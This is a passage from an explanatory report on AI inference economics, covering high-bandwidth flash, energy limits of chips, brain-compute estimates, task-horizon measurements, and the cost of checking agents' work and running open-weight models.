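The long delay has little effect on reading weights, because a model uses its layers in a fixed order and the chip can fetch each layer's weights before they are needed. This requires a buffer of about 1.6 megabytes for each microsecond of delay at this speed. Fetching early is harder for mixture-of-experts models, because the model selects the weights for each token only shortly before using them.

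The bandwidth is still a target. Sixteen dies of Kioxia's XL-Flash, the fastest flash that Son and colleagues cite, deliver only 262 gigabytes a second, a sixth of that target. The first standard, which SK hynix and Sandisk released in August 2026, covers up to 512 gigabytes and 3 terabytes a second per stack (Wang, *SK Hynix, Sandisk release first HBF specs*, 2026), but its slowest grade reaches only about 0.4 terabytes a second. Sandisk plans stacks of 1 and then 1.5 terabytes that use less power, according to ServerNews' *Sandisk спроектировала первый кристалл HBF и готовит выпуск образцов в 2027 году* (2026).

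### Which parts of a model flash can hold

Each write to flash forces charge through a thin insulator and damages it slightly. The fastest and most durable flash, which stores one bit per cell, survives about 100,000 rewrites. Writing is also slow. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing a page takes about 50 microseconds, and that the chip must first erase a whole block of around a thousand pages, which takes 3 milliseconds.

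A model's weights suit flash well because they don't change during inference. Ma and Patterson also suggest storing large, slowly changing reference collections in flash, such as the code database behind a programming assistant. The key-value cache is a poor fit because it grows with every token. Son and colleagues simulated three years of use, a common warranty period, for GPUs that kept both weights and caches in flash. In most cases, the blocks needed far more than 100,000 rewrites.

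Careful scheduling can make flash last longer. In *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026) keep new cache data in HBM and move only older data to flash. Their scheduler prioritizes users whose earlier conversation is still in memory and accepts new requests only while a tenth of the space is free, so the system discards and rewrites fewer caches. For one model on one simulated GPU, this extended the life of the flash from 0.99 to 13.63 years.

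Even storing weights may wear out the flash. Each read slightly disturbs neighbouring cells, so the chip has to rewrite a block after 100,000 to a million reads, according to Oliveira and colleagues. A stack running at full speed reads all its 512 gigabytes in 0.32 seconds, which takes about a thousand reads in every block. Each block would then need rewriting every 31 to 310 seconds, and would use up 100,000 rewrites in five weeks to a year. This is a rough calculation with figures for existing flash, and a stack that was busy a quarter of the time would last four times as long. Oliveira and colleagues propose a spare plane in each die so that rewriting doesn't interrupt reading, but this does little to reduce the wear.

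### How much flash could save

All results so far come from simulations or from Sandisk, and they depend heavily on system size and workload.

Small systems gain the most from flash. In the simulation by Son and colleagues, each GPU has eight stacks of memory. Running Llama 3 405B or Llama 4 Maverick takes at least four GPUs with HBM4 but only one with flash. In most cases, that one GPU also serves more users than each GPU in a group of eight with HBM4. This advantage holds only if the flash reaches its full target bandwidth. With bandwidth closer to that of today's flash, the GPUs often serve fewer users than with HBM, and up to 95% of the memory capacity stays empty.

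Oliveira and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, put only the weights in flash and kept the caches in HBM. Their design generated 2.2 times as many tokens as GPUs with HBM alone and needed 3.1 times fewer GPU packages to give each user a token every 50 milliseconds. It used only about 10% less energy.

Yu and colleagues studied the work of AI agents. The table shows the change compared with GPUs that have eight stacks of HBM and use the same scheduling.

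| Model and task | Memory per GPU | Time to finish | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4 HBM + 4 HBF | +6% | +22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 HBM + 8 HBF | −21% | +16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 HBM + 4 HBF | −45% | −11% |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 HBM + 8 HBF | −52% | −23% |
| GLM-5.2, texts five times as long | 4 HBM + 4 HBF | −82% | −57% |
| GLM-5.2, texts five times as long | 8 HBM + 8 HBF | −84% | −62% |

The rows with four stacks of each are the fairer test of cost, because flash replaces some of the HBM instead of adding to it. The small model does worse with this swap, partly because reading a bit from flash takes twice the energy. The large model finishes much sooner, because its GPUs can keep old caches instead of reloading or recomputing them. But each user waits longer for each token, about 258 milliseconds instead of 161 in the case with ordinary texts.

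The saving also depends on what Sandisk charges. It promises that HBF will have 8 to 16 times the capacity of HBM at a similar cost. If an HBF stack cost as much as a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack at the prices TrendForce expects for 2027, a gigabyte would cost $2.25 to $4.10, compared with $24 to $44 for HBM4. HBF would still cost far more than ordinary flash used to, partly because it stores one bit per cell instead of three or four. Sandisk expects to keep its gross margin at around 80% until 2030, according to TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026). So buyers will get only part of the benefit unless SK hynix or others compete on price.

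Sandisk finished the design of its first HBF die in August 2026. It expects product samples in 2027 and volume production in 2028, though in 2025 it had aimed for the first samples in the second half of 2026. According to StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die*, the dies still have to reach their target speed and an economic yield, survive stacking, and pass heat and endurance tests, and customers need new software. Google and Meta are in the group supporting the technology, but TrendForce says Nvidia has announced no plans to use it. Volume production could plausibly slip to 2029.

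If HBF reaches its promised speed, it will mainly lower the purchase price of a machine that can run a very large model. DeepSeek's R1 needs four B200s, which together cost $120,000 to $160,000, just to hold its 671 billion weights. A single similar chip with half its HBM replaced by flash could hold the whole model. R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, so four flash stacks could deliver up to 170 tokens a second to a single user. Large operators gain less per token because they already own enough GPUs to spread a model across them. Son and colleagues found that, on 16 GPUs with long texts, flash raised the output of Llama 4 Maverick by 4% when users needed quick answers and by 15% when they could wait a day.

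## How little energy a computation can use

A chip uses most of its energy to charge wires and move data, and much less to switch its transistors. According to a 2023 estimate, ordinary chips could become at most about 200 times as efficient as that year's best GPU, and Nvidia's newest chip has achieved little of that gain. But electricity makes up only about 7% of the cost of running AI chips in a large data centre, so better efficiency alone would barely lower the price of a token.

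### Where the energy goes

The relation behind Dennard scaling also gives the energy that a circuit uses to charge or drain a wire when it changes one bit:

energy per bit = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

A wire's capacitance grows with its length. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre for wires on a chip. At 0.7 volts, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 50 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), and sending it one centimetre takes about 500.

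Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts and has 80 billion transistors running at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, which is typical, each switch uses about 0.05 femtojoules, including the energy used by the short wires attached to the transistor. Sending a bit one millimetre takes as much energy as a thousand such switches. Shrinking transistors widens this gap, because smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but a millimetre of wire has had about the same capacitance since at least 2007.

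Reading data from a separate memory chip takes even more energy. In *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, Lee and Bruck (2026) collected figures that engineers at Stanford and Google published for two generations of chips.

| Operation | 45 nm (published 2014) | 7 nm (published 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two 32-bit integers | 0.1 pJ | 0.03 pJ |
| One FP32 operation | up to 3.7 pJ | 1.3 pJ |
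| Reading 64 bits from ordinary DRAM | 1,300–2,600 pJ | 1,300 pJ |
| Reading 64 bits from HBM | – | 250–450 pJ |

Arithmetic became about three times as efficient between the two generations, while reading ordinary DRAM improved little or not at all. According to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015), switching a memory cell takes little more energy than switching a logic circuit, and most of the energy used to read memory goes into carrying the data from the cell to the outside. Reading memory on the processor therefore takes much less energy, because the data travels a shorter distance. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) reports that on a 45-nanometre chip, multiplying two 16-bit integers took 0.62 picojoules, reading one from a large block of SRAM took 11, and reading one from DRAM took 640.

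These figures are old, but recent measurements of HBM are similar. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, read data from the memory of three Nvidia H200s as fast as they could. The memory drew 248 watts, about a third of the chip's power limit, and delivered 4.52 terabytes a second. That is 6.9 picojoules per bit, or about 440 for 64 bits. In their model, HBM4, the newest generation, uses 0 to 6% less energy per bit at full speed than HBM3E.

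Some companies have tried to avoid moving data between memory and a separate processor by putting small processors inside the memory chips. UPMEM, one such company, claimed its chips were 20 times as efficient. Lee and Bruck cite an independent test in which the chips used 11 to 20% less energy on some database operations and 58% more on others.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum for one step of ordinary computing, which is erasing a bit:

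minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961 from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of the circuit into one. The total number of possible states cannot shrink, so the surroundings have to gain some by absorbing heat. Chips erase bits constantly. For example, an AND gate that outputs 0 could have had any of three pairs of inputs, and once the circuit discards the inputs, it has no record of which pair it was.

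The H100's 0.05 femtojoules per switch is about 17,000 times Landauer's minimum. Part of the gap exists because bits must be reliable. Random thermal motion flips a bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At Landauer's minimum, this probability is one half, so the bit is useless. The H100 makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second, so it would need about 55 kT per bit, or 80 times Landauer's minimum, to have less than one error a day. Ordinary circuits lose all of that energy as heat at every switch.

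The remaining factor of about 200 comes mostly from the voltage. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that a normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. A signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire, but the wires have to operate the transistors, so they carry the higher voltage too. Because the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, each wire uses roughly 500,000 times as much energy as it would need just to carry the signal.

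### The limit for ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient an ordinary digital chip could become if designers optimized it only for energy. Their model adds two terms:

energy per operation = (transistors switched × energy per switch) + (wires charged × length × capacitance per length × voltage²)

The estimate assumes one wire for each transistor that switches, and uses 4-bit arithmetic because it needs the least energy. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch each cycle. The upper figure of 3,000 allows for control circuits and more frequent switching.

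| Input | H100 or similar chips | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, with wires | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J, without wires |
| Transistors switched per operation | about 15,000 (16-bit) | 30 to 3,000 (4-bit) |
| Wire capacitance per millimetre | 0.2 pF | 0.02 to 0.2 pF |
| Wire length per transistor | 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

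Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gave a geometric mean limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules per operation. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit (FP16) operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. On that basis, the H100's efficiency could improve about 207-fold, with a likely range of 40 to 1,000.

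The same calculation works for Rubin, Nvidia's current chip. Nvidia says it can do up to 35,000 trillion FP4 operations a second, or 4,000 trillion in FP16, without skipping zeros. Its power draw is less certain, but AgentWiki lists 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the setting.

| Chip and format | Operations per joule | Room below the average limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 trillion | 207× |
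| Rubin, FP16 | 1.7–2.2 trillion | 130–170× |
| Rubin, FP4 | 15–19 trillion | 240–310× |

The room for improvement looks larger in FP4 because real chips gain less from short numbers than Ho and colleagues assumed. Rubin is about 9 times as fast in FP4 as in FP16, while their assumption predicts 16 times. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured a B200 at exactly twice the speed in FP4 as in FP8, compared with a predicted four times. Much of a chip's energy goes into moving bits, and that energy falls only in proportion to the number of bits moved.

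Studies have found that the energy efficiency of chips improved by 34 to 55% a year in the past. At that pace, a 200- to 300-fold improvement would take 12 to 20 years, but the pace is unlikely to last. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, voltage falls only to 0.6 volts by 2037, transistor spacing shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometres, and wire capacitance stays the same. These changes would reduce the energy for charging wires by only about 40%. Most of any further gain would have to come from simpler circuits that switch fewer transistors per operation. Much lower voltages would also make the chip slower, so its owner would have to buy more silicon to produce the same number of tokens.

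The estimate also leaves out reading from memory, which uses most of the energy when a model serves one user. Reading a 4-bit weight from HBM4 takes 27 picojoules at Olgun and colleagues' highest figure. The two operations that use the weight take 0.13 picojoules on Rubin, even if all the chip's power is attributed to arithmetic. Each read would have to serve about 200 users before arithmetic used as much energy as memory. For small batches, shortening the path to memory would save far more energy than improving the arithmetic circuits.

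### Is the brain near the limit?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a hundredth of what Rubin draws. Estimates of how much the brain computes differ by orders of magnitude. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it is about three times as efficient as Rubin in FP4. If it performs 10¹⁸, the figure Lee and Bruck use, it is about 3,000 times as efficient as Rubin and ten times as efficient as the average limit for ordinary chips.

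The difference in energy use between an AI and a human brain can be small over a whole task. DeepSeek's R1-0528 used an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME problem. The hypothetical $56,000 machine with 50 users uses one joule per token, so it would use 23 kilojoules to generate that many. A contestant's brain uses about 14 kilojoules in the twelve minutes available for each problem.

Users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, had a long dispute about whether anything could be much more efficient than the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could quickly become far more capable than people, had written that the brain was about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit. If Cannell is right, AI hardware that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room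 left to improve.

Cannell's main step is to treat a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron. He assumes that passing a bit from one tile to the next takes at least as much energy as storing it reliably. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what real chips use, and 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's wiring. He gets a similar figure for the synapses by treating each as an analog multiplier that needs many charged particles to be precise. Both estimates are within a factor of about 10 to 100 of the brain's actual consumption.

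Critics reject the tile model. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil points out that physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one, and that a device could recover most of the energy that keeps a bit reliable. Byrnes adds that all parts of a short wire change voltage together, so no bit passes from tile to tile. He thinks Cannell's figure matches real chips by coincidence, because the chips' energy losses come from the voltage that transistors need.

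One participant offered an ordinary coaxial cable as a counterexample, calculating that a 100-metre cable could carry 160 billion bits a second and lose 0.9 watts as heat. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. Cannell replied that thicker wires save energy but take up more space, and that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit they switch. He agreed that he should have said so every time.

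The organizer of a prize for the best arguments was at first sympathetic to Cannell but became much more sceptical, calling the tile model "likely invalid" in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. The physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain was anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). The critics have the stronger argument about physics, but the two sides disagree less about conventional chips. Cannell thought GPUs could improve by a factor of 10 to 100, and the upper half of that range overlaps with the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Erdil, who co-wrote that estimate, was among the critics who won the prize.

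The dispute matters little for the cost of AI. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the brain's 20 watts would cost a fifth of a cent an hour. A machine that needed 100 times as much power would use only 20 cents of electricity an hour.

### Reversible and analog computing

A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backward, so it never has to erase a bit and Landauer's limit doesn't apply. Its circuits would raise and lower voltages gradually and recover most of the charge's energy instead of turning it into heat. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) says that ideas from this field already save some energy in ordinary chips. Laboratory devices built for the purpose have come close to Landauer's limit, but Riedel distinguished them from useful, scalable computers. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, said that most statistical physicists regard reversible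 computing as a non-starter (Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020)).

Cost is another obstacle, because recovering more of the charge takes more time. If a circuit used a tenth of the energy but took ten times as long, the hypothetical machine would need ten times as many transistors for the same output. It would save $0.18 an hour on electricity but spend an extra $1.80 an hour on transistors.

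Analog computing replaces digital arithmetic with a physical process. A common design stores each weight as the resistance of a memory cell, where it stays during the computation. The chip applies the inputs as electrical pulses, each cell passes a current that depends on its weight, and the currents add up on a shared wire. But the chip must then convert the result back to digital form, and each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many electrons. *TimeFloats* (2024) describes a design that would perform 22 trillion operations per joule on roughly 8-bit numbers, about two to three times as many as Rubin. Converting the sums to digital form uses 2.4 of the 5.8 picojoules needed for each batch of 128 operations. The figure for Rubin covers a complete chip with its memory, while the figure for TimeFloats covers only the array and the circuits around it, so the real advantage would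 be smaller.

### Electricity's share of the cost

Epoch AI assumes that a large American data centre pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, runs at 71% of its capacity on average, and uses another 14% on top for cooling and other losses. For each megawatt of computing equipment, the yearly bill is

1,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 = $590,000

That is 7% of the total cost of $8.5 million a year, so even chips that needed no electricity would save only 7%. GPUs use about 40% of the power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so halving their energy use would save between 1 and 2% of the total.

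Efficient chips also need less cooling and a smaller power connection. If the building and its connection cost $12 million per megawatt, and 13% of that is counted each year, as Epoch AI does for buildings, they would add $1.6 million per megawatt a year, or 18% of the total cost. Even if better efficiency eliminated both this cost and the cost of electricity, the price of computing would fall by only a quarter.

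At the prices TrendForce expects in 2027, the HBM4 memory in one of Nvidia's Rubin chips costs as much as the electricity to run the chip nonstop for four to seven years. Nvidia plans for 40,000 of these chips on a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts each. At Epoch AI's electricity price, each chip would use about $1,800 of electricity a year.

Efficiency will matter more if hardware becomes cheap. If the hypothetical machine sold for a third of its price, electricity would rise from 11% to 27% of its hourly cost. At one joule per token and 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a million tokens use 2.8 cents of electricity, even if the machine is free.

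## How much hardware human-level inference needs

Estimates of the hardware needed to match the brain's computing speed range from a tiny fraction of one AI chip to dozens of chips or more. Estimates can also be based on models that already do skilled work. These models need less arithmetic than most brain estimates suggest, but a large one needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory. On many tasks, the computing already costs far less than a person's time, and checking the result can cost more than producing it.

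### Estimates from the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, compared a piece of the nervous system with computer programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1 million points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

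The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This last step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, a thin and specialized tissue.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computation from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The rate of 200 per second is close to the maximum at which neurons can fire. On average they fire about once a second or less, and using one calculation per second would lower the total to 10¹⁴. But a single calculation may not be enough to reproduce what a connection does.

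Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined four methods for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy:

- Simulating the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Nobody knows how much detail a simulation needs, so the cost of each signal is largely a guess.
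- Scaling up from one function, as Moravec did. Newer versions compare the visual cortex with image-recognition models. The two do not do quite the same job, and it is unclear how much of the cortex the comparison should count.
- Using the brain's energy supply. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second under Landauer's limit. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more FLOP/s than that. It may do far fewer.
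- Measuring how much information neurons send one another. This needs an assumption about how much computing goes with each message, and brains and computers may differ greatly in that.

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, which might be very hard to write. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

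### What that much computing costs

Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16, excluding the speedup from skipping zeros. The chip costs $1.00 an hour if a price of $35,000, the middle of its reported range, is spread over four years (35,040 hours). The table counts each of Moravec's instructions or Kurzweil's calculations as one FLOP.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | B200s needed | Chip cost per hour |
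|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, simulation, low end | 10¹³ | 0.004 | 0.4 cents |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.04 | 4 cents |
| Carlsmith, central guess | 10¹⁵ | 0.4 | 40 cents |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 8 | $8 |
| Carlsmith, simulation, high end | 10¹⁷ | 40 | $40 |

The rest of the server, power and cooling roughly triple these costs. The server with eight B300s that Wani and colleagues priced comes to about $2.90 an hour per chip. At that rate, the computing power in Carlsmith's central guess costs $1.16 an hour, well below a skilled wage in any rich country. The computing power in the high-end estimate costs $116 an hour, more than most skilled people earn. The brain estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether human-level inference is cheap.

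### Why equal FLOP/s does not give equal ability

Hardware reached these speeds before AI could do most skilled work. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16, which matches Carlsmith's central guess. The RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card from the same year, comes close to Moravec's figure. The H100 can run many of today's open models, which are far more capable than the models of 2022. Most of the improvement comes from how developers design and train the models.

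A processor also needs enough memory to use its speed. If each of the brain's synapses stores one byte, the brain holds at least 100,000 gigabytes, equal to the memory of 520 B200s. Reading all of it once a second would take the combined bandwidth of about 13 B200s. A single B200 therefore compares much less favorably with the brain in memory than in FLOP/s.

However, a model can work differently from a brain. It can store facts more compactly, and it needs no circuits for breathing or balance. The abilities of existing models are therefore better evidence of how much hardware is needed than a count of synapses is.

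### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives people and models the same tasks, most of them in software. A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour.

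The 27-hour horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, taking into account that people differ in speed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving a range of 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

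Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't reflect equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

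Horizons are much shorter in everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers handed to AI agents. In October, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These results suggest a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better task selection may explain part of the improvement.

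Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap when agents have to succeed 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios depend on the extrapolation, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. But the OpenAI figures alone show that results on well-defined tests overstate what an agent can finish unaided in ordinary work.

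AI models are particularly weak at judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Physics calculations for under $3

The cheapest skilled work so far is work with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. One problem, about black holes, builds on an earlier paper, and a co-author of that paper took about a day to adapt its calculation.

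Each agent worked alone, with web search and the ability to write and run programs. The table shows the total cost at list prices, divided first by all 50 problems and then by the number solved.

| Model | Solved | Cost per problem | Cost per solved problem | Output tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 | 143,000 |
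| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 | 115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open) | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 (open) | 21 | $6.23 | $14.84 | 194,000 |

If an expert costs $100 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $800, over 300 times what GPT-6 Astra cost. The model would still be cheaper if the expert needed only one hour. The experts' solutions also contained errors, which the researchers found after first marking several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong.

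The cost per solved problem leaves out the work of checking whether each answer is right. The researchers knew the answers in advance, but a physicist with a new problem would have to check. If checking takes an hour, the total rises from $2.33 to about $102, and the saving over an $800 day of work falls from more than 300-fold to about eightfold. Cutting the computing cost from $2 to 20 cents would then barely change the total. DeepSeek's model got almost half of the problems wrong, so its user would often pay for the check and still have no answer.

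The problems also start after much of a physicist's work is done, which includes choosing a question worth asking and turning it into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues report that agents tend to propose uninteresting problems and are poor at switching to a related question when the first proves too hard, but they base this on their own experience and on conversations, not on measurements. They also ran each test only once, and they could not rule out that information about the answers had leaked, because some of the specialists had used AI on their problems.

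### The cost of checking and failure

When a person checks an agent's work and redoes whatever it gets wrong, the cost of a task is

cost with AI = agent's attempt + checking + (1 − success rate) × cost of a person doing the task

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate for research work. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. That is about $53 per agent-hour, although this calculation divides a median by an average. Suppose an attempt costs $50 and a researcher who costs $100 an hour takes half an hour to check it. Each attempt then costs $100 including checking, while a three-hour task costs $300 without AI.

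| Case | Attempt | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% success | $50 | $50 | $162 | $262 |
| 46% success, free computing | $0 | $50 | $162 | $212 |
| 90% success | $50 | $50 | $30 | $130 |

A better model saves far more here than free computing does. If checking took 75 minutes instead of 30, using the agent in the first row would cost more than having the researcher do the task. The formula leaves out the damage from mistakes the checker misses.

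Agents fail more often on long tasks, but OpenAI's data suggest the risk grows fairly slowly with length. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour of work, a success rate of 46% on three-hour tasks would mean 21% on six-hour ones. The actual rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%, though researchers may have delegated only the long tasks they expected agents to manage.

Similar proportions appear in ordinary office work. McKinsey estimated that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the running cost of one customer-service task in a bank, and tokens only 20 to 25% (EconoTimes, *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs*, 2026). Halving the price of tokens would therefore cut the task's running cost by 10 to 13%. In *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Saccocio and Thompson (2026) report that experienced workers graded AI output on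 more than 6,000 text-based tasks and found the best models' work usable without changes about two-thirds of the time. Saccocio and Thompson argue that getting from usually right to reliably right is often the most expensive step.

Setting up a system can also cost more than it saves. In an earlier study of about 1,000 visual tasks, such as checking ingredients for spoilage, the MIT group found that the tasks worth automating with computer vision accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for all of them. A corner bakery, unlike a large bread factory, could not spread the cost of a custom system over millions of loaves. Language models lower this barrier because firms can pay by the token.

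Some agents are cheaper than people even by the hour. In *Agent经济学拐点*, 赵 reports figures from the investment firm a16z for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. These agents cost $6 to $8 an hour, compared with about $10 for outsourced staff in India and $30 to $45 for office staff in the United States. On a standard test of such work, the best model completed 85% of the tasks and people about 72%. But an agent may do more or less work in an hour than a person, and a business process with many steps fails if any step fails. a16z also invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the result.

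Heavy users can spend more on agents than on staff. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, who said his team's computing cost was "far beyond the costs of the employees". A software engineer in Stockholm probably spent more than a salary on Claude. A low price per task need not lead to a low total bill, because one engineer can run many agents at once. Since the engineer also gets more done that way, high bills don't prove that AI is the more expensive way to do a given task.

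None of these comparisons covers physical work. A robot's motors, sensors and repairs cost money however cheap its computing becomes. Its controller also has to respond within a fraction of a second, which makes it harder to process requests from many robots in large batches on a shared processor.

### A machine for an open-weight model

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that anyone may download and run on their own hardware, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. At one byte per weight and 40 tokens a second, a machine for one user needs 671 gigabytes of memory plus room for the key-value cache, 1.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s of processing speed. That processing speed is about a third of Carlsmith's lowest figure for the brain and a thousandth of a B200's peak, but the weights alone fill the memory of three and a half B200s. Memory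 therefore accounts for almost all of the cost of a machine for one user.

Twelve ordinary 64-gigabyte DDR5 modules can hold the model more cheaply than four B200s. The DDR5 price in the table is calculated from the August 2026 price of $3,399 for 128 gigabytes. The speeds are upper limits set by bandwidth.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Tokens per second, one user | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
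| Four B200s | 768 GB | 32 TB/s | 860 | $120,000–160,000, chips only |
| Twelve DDR5 modules | 768 GB | 0.6 TB/s | 17 | about $20,000, memory only |

Neither price covers a complete machine. At the rate for the B300 server, four GPUs would cost about $500,000 over five years, including power and cooling. The DDR5 machine also needs a server processor with twelve memory channels, a board and a power supply. A year earlier, its memory would have cost about $3,400.

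Storing each weight in fewer bits helps the DDR5 machine most. At 4.5 bits per weight, R1 takes up 377 gigabytes and the speed limit rises to 29 tokens a second, with some loss of accuracy. Twelve 48-gigabyte modules would then be enough, for about $15,000.

Whether 17 tokens a second counts as human speed depends on how many tokens the model generates. R1-0528 used 23,000 tokens on an average AIME problem, which would take about 23 minutes at that speed, almost twice as long as a contestant has per problem. DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash generated 460,000 tokens per physics problem, which would take almost eight hours at the same speed, about as long as the expert's working day. It also had to process about 257,000 new input tokens per problem. For a model of R1's size, processing them would take at least another hour on a processor that sustained 5 trillion FLOP/s, but only seconds on a B200.

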